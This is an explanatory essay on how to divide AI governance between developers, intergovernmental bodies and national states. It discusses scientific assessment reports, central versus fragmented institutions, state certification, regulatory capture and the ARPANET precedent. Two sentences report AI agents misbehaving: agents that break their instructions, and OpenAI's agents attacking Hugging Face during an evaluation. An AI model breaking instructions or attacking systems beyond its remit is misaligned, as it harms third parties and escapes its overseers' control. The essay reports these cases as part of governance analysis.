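2. Intergovernmental bodies have the standing to speak for the people whom AI affects.
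3. Each does the other's task badly. An intergovernmental body would be too slow to run research at the frontier, and companies that write their own norms have a conflict of interest.

If these are all true, developers should set the research agenda and intergovernmental bodies should set the norms.

### How well the premises hold

Developers have the chips, the staff and the unpublished results. But a company can know how to make a model better at programming without knowing whether the world needs that more than it needs better ways to detect deception. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, adds that developers do not fully understand what they are building, because they enlarge a model, observe what it can do and then adjust. They still know more about their models than anyone else, which is a good reason to let them decide how to do the research but a weaker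 reason to let them decide its purpose.

The UN can claim to speak for almost every state, which no company can. However, governments cast the votes there, and they do not always represent the people AI affects, least of all those their own police use AI to monitor.

Other kinds of organisation can also represent people. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable wood, gives environmental, social and economic groups equal shares of the vote in its assembly. ICANN, the private non-profit that administers internet domain names, works well, but many states complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, use such examples to describe a trade-off in which private bodies tend to be faster and more effective, while broad intergovernmental ones tend to be more legitimate. Intergovernmental bodies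 therefore have a better claim than developers to speak for the public, but other organisations can have a claim too.

Intergovernmental negotiation can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). A negotiation of that length starting in May 2019, when the OECD adopted its AI principles, would end in December 2026. Nobody could run a frontier research programme that way, but governments can provide the money and leave the research to scientists, as at CERN.

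Companies have been better at writing norms than the argument for dividing the roles implies. Safety frameworks and Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggest that they are fairly good at drafting norms but bad at binding themselves to them.

The argument also leaves out national governments and the EU, although they are the ones that can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. Even if all three premises were true, somebody would still have to enforce the norms.

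### Why one scientific assessment may not be enough

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea of comparative advantage to reviews of the science. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argue that no single institution can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because inclusiveness, speed and rigour conflict. The paper came out of an expert workshop held in July 2024, while governments were still negotiating over a UN panel.

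Including more countries means covering more subjects. Many poorer countries, and powers such as China and France, may worry more about missing out on AI than about the dangers of the most advanced models. Even among the governments that advised on the first International AI Safety Report, Ireland's representative objected that the interim version was "excessively negative". A report confined to the dangers of the most advanced AI may not persuade such governments to act, but one that covered everything would take longer and give them more to dispute.

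Speed conflicts with rigour because AI researchers often publish important results without peer review, and companies keep much of the newest data private. Report writers can wait for peer review and describe last year's models, or they can accept figures that a company chose to share.

Rigour also conflicts with inclusiveness. Independent scientists are best placed to judge the evidence. Governments more readily accept conclusions they helped to write, but their involvement can weaken the findings. Critics have accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

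Pouget and colleagues recommend two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its main contribution would be political legitimacy. Independent academics would write a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and an organisation other than the UN would host it. The UN could formally request the annual report as a source for its own, and the two could share experts, but a delay to one should not hold up the other.

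The paper rates three possible hosts for the annual report. Robustness here means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

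The network's "strong" rating for robustness now looks too high, since its members have dropped "safety" from its name and the United States was not among the participants in its third joint test. None of the three took over the report, which Britain's AI Security Institute still helps to run.

The UN did nearly the opposite of what the paper recommended. Its panel reports every year, and governments do not approve the findings. This arrangement is closer to that of UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments review drafts without approving them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model suited radiation because the science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. They warned that a scientist-led UN process on AI might dilute the discussion of risk and still fail to win political support.

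The first half of the warning has not come true so far, since the panel wrote bluntly about AI agents that break their instructions. The second half looks better founded, because the United States voted against the panel's members. But a bigger role for governments might not have won American support either. Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, notes that the United States has also withdrawn from climate agreements and the World Health Organization. As a result, there are now two annual reviews led by scientists, but no slower review that governments must endorse.

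Both reviews still depend on what companies disclose. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national safety institutes, collect developers' data and remove confidential details before passing it on. This could work well for routine data, such as how often people misuse a model, but companies would be less likely to share an embarrassing test result unless the law required it.

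### One central body or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp ask whether governments should put AI under one international organisation or leave it to many. They take most of their evidence from the history of trade and environmental agreements.

A central body would have more power than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to use chemicals called HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Every extra forum also costs money to attend, and poor countries and campaign groups can least afford that expense.

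However, a central body takes a long time to create and may adapt badly. If it fails, all its functions fail at once. It also gives lobbyists a single target, although a rich company can afford to lobby a dozen forums too. The hardest problem is that broad membership usually means weak rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval. A central AI body that included both the United States and China would probably have to make similar concessions.

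When there are many bodies, governments and companies can choose the one that suits them. Cihon and colleagues find that this "forum shopping" can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN development body to more favourable venues, ending at the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. Campaigners against land mines won a ban after leaving a stalled forum. In 2026 Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord but did not join the Paris Call, which suggests that AI companies also choose the forums that suit them.

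*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) favours a single intergovernmental organisation, new or repurposed, as the focal point for national policies. Cihon and colleagues are more cautious because they think a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, since it would block better ones. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps.

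By late 2026, outright contradictions seem rare, and the OECD's definition of AI has helped with coordination. The largest gap is that governments have not agreed on how much risk is too much. A new organisation would not necessarily fill this gap, because its members would be the same governments that disagree. Cihon and colleagues make the broader point that the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural.

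### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a way to give national governments the job that the three premises leave out. Their International AI Organization would certify states, and each state would regulate its own companies. It would work in four steps:

1. The member states agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into law and sets up a regulator to enforce them.
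3. The organisation checks each state's laws, and whether its regulator can really enforce them, before it certifies the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states, and may stop selling them advanced chips.

The standards could, for example, require three licences: one to train and release a model whose training takes more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, one for the company that trains it, and one for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Trager and colleagues expected these limits to change with the technology.

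The UN's civil aviation agency already works this way. It audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines itself. The United States can then ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

One advantage of this design is that foreign inspectors would not need to enter OpenAI's offices, which makes it harder for a rival state to steal secrets. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. Under this scheme only Chinese regulators would need that access, although the international organisation would then have to judge their work without seeing the models. Certification could also require states to put the import ban into law in advance. The ban would then apply to an offender by default, whereas under most treaties a government has to act to impose a penalty. Trager and colleagues cite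 research finding that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims.

The comparison with aviation has a serious flaw, however, because a ban works there only when foreign airlines need to land in the United States, whereas in AI the United States is the main supplier. If it stayed out, the certified countries would have to ban American models and every product built on them, and much of the harm would fall on their own hospitals and businesses. A small group of states could hardly sustain such a ban. The EU might, but the threat would be far more credible if the United States joined at the start or if good alternatives to American models existed. Enforcement would also need new methods, because customs officers cannot stop software at a border.

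### Whether norms arrive too late

One objection to dividing the roles is that choosing what to research is already a choice about society. This concern underlies Leslie and colleagues' question about who decides. A company that puts its best staff on automating AI research rather than medical diagnosis affects which jobs disappear and which dangers governments have to prepare for. By the time an international body has agreed on a norm, the system exists and people depend on it. Kim makes the related point that companies built the foundations of today's AI before anyone had asked how to govern it.

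The best reply comes from Kim's own example of genetically modified crops. When these crops reached farms in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to show that a product was safe. They did not try to outdo the biotechnology companies' research. Norms about products can still influence research, because a company that knows it will have to prove a crop safe has a reason to choose a different crop at the start.

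Starting public rules at release works less well when a company can use its invention without selling it. A modified crop earns nothing until it leaves the laboratory, but Anthropic's unreleased models already speed up its research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before OpenAI had sold anything from the run. The objection therefore refutes the case for starting public rules at release, but not the case for norms that apply earlier, such as a licence for large training runs or a duty to report internal AI use.

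### Capture by the companies that supply the expertise

Officials who know little about AI have to rely on outside expertise, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies supplying it have their own interests at stake. The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how this could happen in American AI policy. But Wei and colleagues also regard industry participation as an important part of policymaking, so excluding companies altogether would have drawbacks.

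*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", and companies breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously.

These figures suggest that such tactics are widespread, but not that they worked. A company that says a rule will stifle innovation is trying to influence legislators, but they may ignore the claim, and occasionally the claim will be correct.

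Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one possible route to regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm American regulators with technical information through public comments on proposed rules. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture.

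A developer that describes its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, so counting citations may miss the advantage that worries people. Companies can also meet officials in private. According to Chatham House, the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

Groups other than technology companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that professions whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and the media, would also try to influence a central government regulator. A rule-making body that excluded AI developers could therefore still protect other groups' business interests.

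The most convincing reply to the capture objection is that it is a reason to protect rule-making from industry influence, not to leave the rules to companies, which would be capture by default. Public bodies need their own testers to check what developers tell them. Birhane and colleagues would add binding rules on contacts between officials and industry, modelled partly on those that campaigners won against tobacco companies. Few international bodies employ people who can test a frontier model, so for now most would have to borrow national experts.

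### The ARPANET precedent

States have directed research at a technological frontier before. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, a computer network that connected its first four university computers in 1969. For about two decades, according to Kim, the department's research agency (DARPA) set the agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols by which computers exchange data, and universities built the technical foundations. Private firms worked within that framework. When many more firms entered in the 1990s, the basic protocols were already public, so the government kept some influence over how the internet worked.

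The precedent shows that companies direct frontier AI research because of who invested in it, not because the research requires companies to direct it. A different pattern of investment could change who directs it.

DARPA's role in the development of networking would be hard to repeat with AI. Kim explains that private investors held back from networking because they did not know whether it would be profitable, so the state had to move first. The profits from machine learning were visible early, and a few companies already had the data and the engineers. A government that wanted DARPA's former role would have to compete with these companies for chips and staff, or take control by law.

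ARPANET is also a poor argument for international direction. The US Department of Defense set the priorities of a network that later connected the world, and other countries had no vote. Public funding made the research accountable to Americans at best. A Brazilian who distrusts OpenAI to set its own research agenda might not trust the Pentagon much more to set it.

### Whether national institutions should do both

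Some governments would give neither task to an international body. The United States rejects global rules, and Chatham House sees little reason for it to accept them, since it hosts many of the largest companies and can regulate them itself. Countries also have courts, budgets and, in democracies, voters who can remove the people in charge. *International AI Institutions* describes a version of this approach in which countries regulate at home and rely on other countries to adopt their rules. The usual example is the "Brussels effect", the EU's ability to set standards that others follow. Chatham House finds that this effect has not yet appeared in AI, because many potential imitators have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States and China.

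The main reply is that harm crosses borders. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues note that AI built in one country may do damage in another, and that companies may move to wherever the rules are loosest. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns of a race to the bottom if states with weaker regulation gain a competitive edge. But Bengio and colleagues also accept that coordination limits sovereignty, takes a long time, and leaves fewer countries free to try something different.

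The case for international norms is strong for cyberattacks and engineered pathogens but weak for software that marks school exams, where countries might learn more by trying different rules than by sharing one. For the more dangerous uses, leaving everything to national institutions would suit only the few countries that host a frontier developer. Peru's parliament can regulate how Peruvians use a model, but it can't decide what Anthropic studies next. In practice, American and Chinese institutions would set both research agendas and norms for everyone else.

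### Four ways to divide the work

Splitting research from norms is only one possible division, and the sources contain at least four.

| Basis of the division | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Companies explore freely until a large training run or a release, when public rules begin | A model can cause harm inside the company |
| Type of risk | International bodies handle dangers that cross borders, and states handle the rest | The same model can pose both |
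| Function | Separate bodies assess the science, set norms, enforce them or do research | The body with the knowledge may have no power, and the reverse |
| Level of government | International bodies set minimum standards, states enforce them, and companies work out the details | It fails if the states that host the developers stay out |

A division by stage is the easiest to explain to a company, because the company can see when its obligations begin. Whether it works depends almost entirely on when they begin. Obligations that began at the start of a large training run would cover much more of the automation of AI research than obligations that began at release, which would miss most of it.

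Dividing the roles by type of risk would keep an international body's task manageable. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could cover a set of linked issues, such as AI in cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons. Trager and colleagues would separate civilian from military AI because they expect arms control to take longer. But the line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw when a bank and a defence ministry buy the same coding agent, and an agent that repairs the bank's software can also break into it.

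The three premises would divide the roles by function, as would the Carnegie paper with its two reports. *International AI Institutions* goes further, sorting proposed institutions by seven functions, including emergency response and sharing AI's benefits. Specialised bodies can be very good at their own tasks. The UN panel shows the drawback, since it can identify an urgent question about OpenAI's training methods but cannot make OpenAI answer it.

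A division by level of government looks the most promising, because it gives public bodies some say over research without asking them to run it. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) argues that firms can complement regulation by governing themselves, but that government policy can hold them more accountable. Under such a division, an international standard might require developers to notify a regulator before they let a new model help train its successor. An American regulator would check that OpenAI had done so and could refuse permission, but OpenAI would still choose the experiments. The United States currently has no federal regulator with that job.
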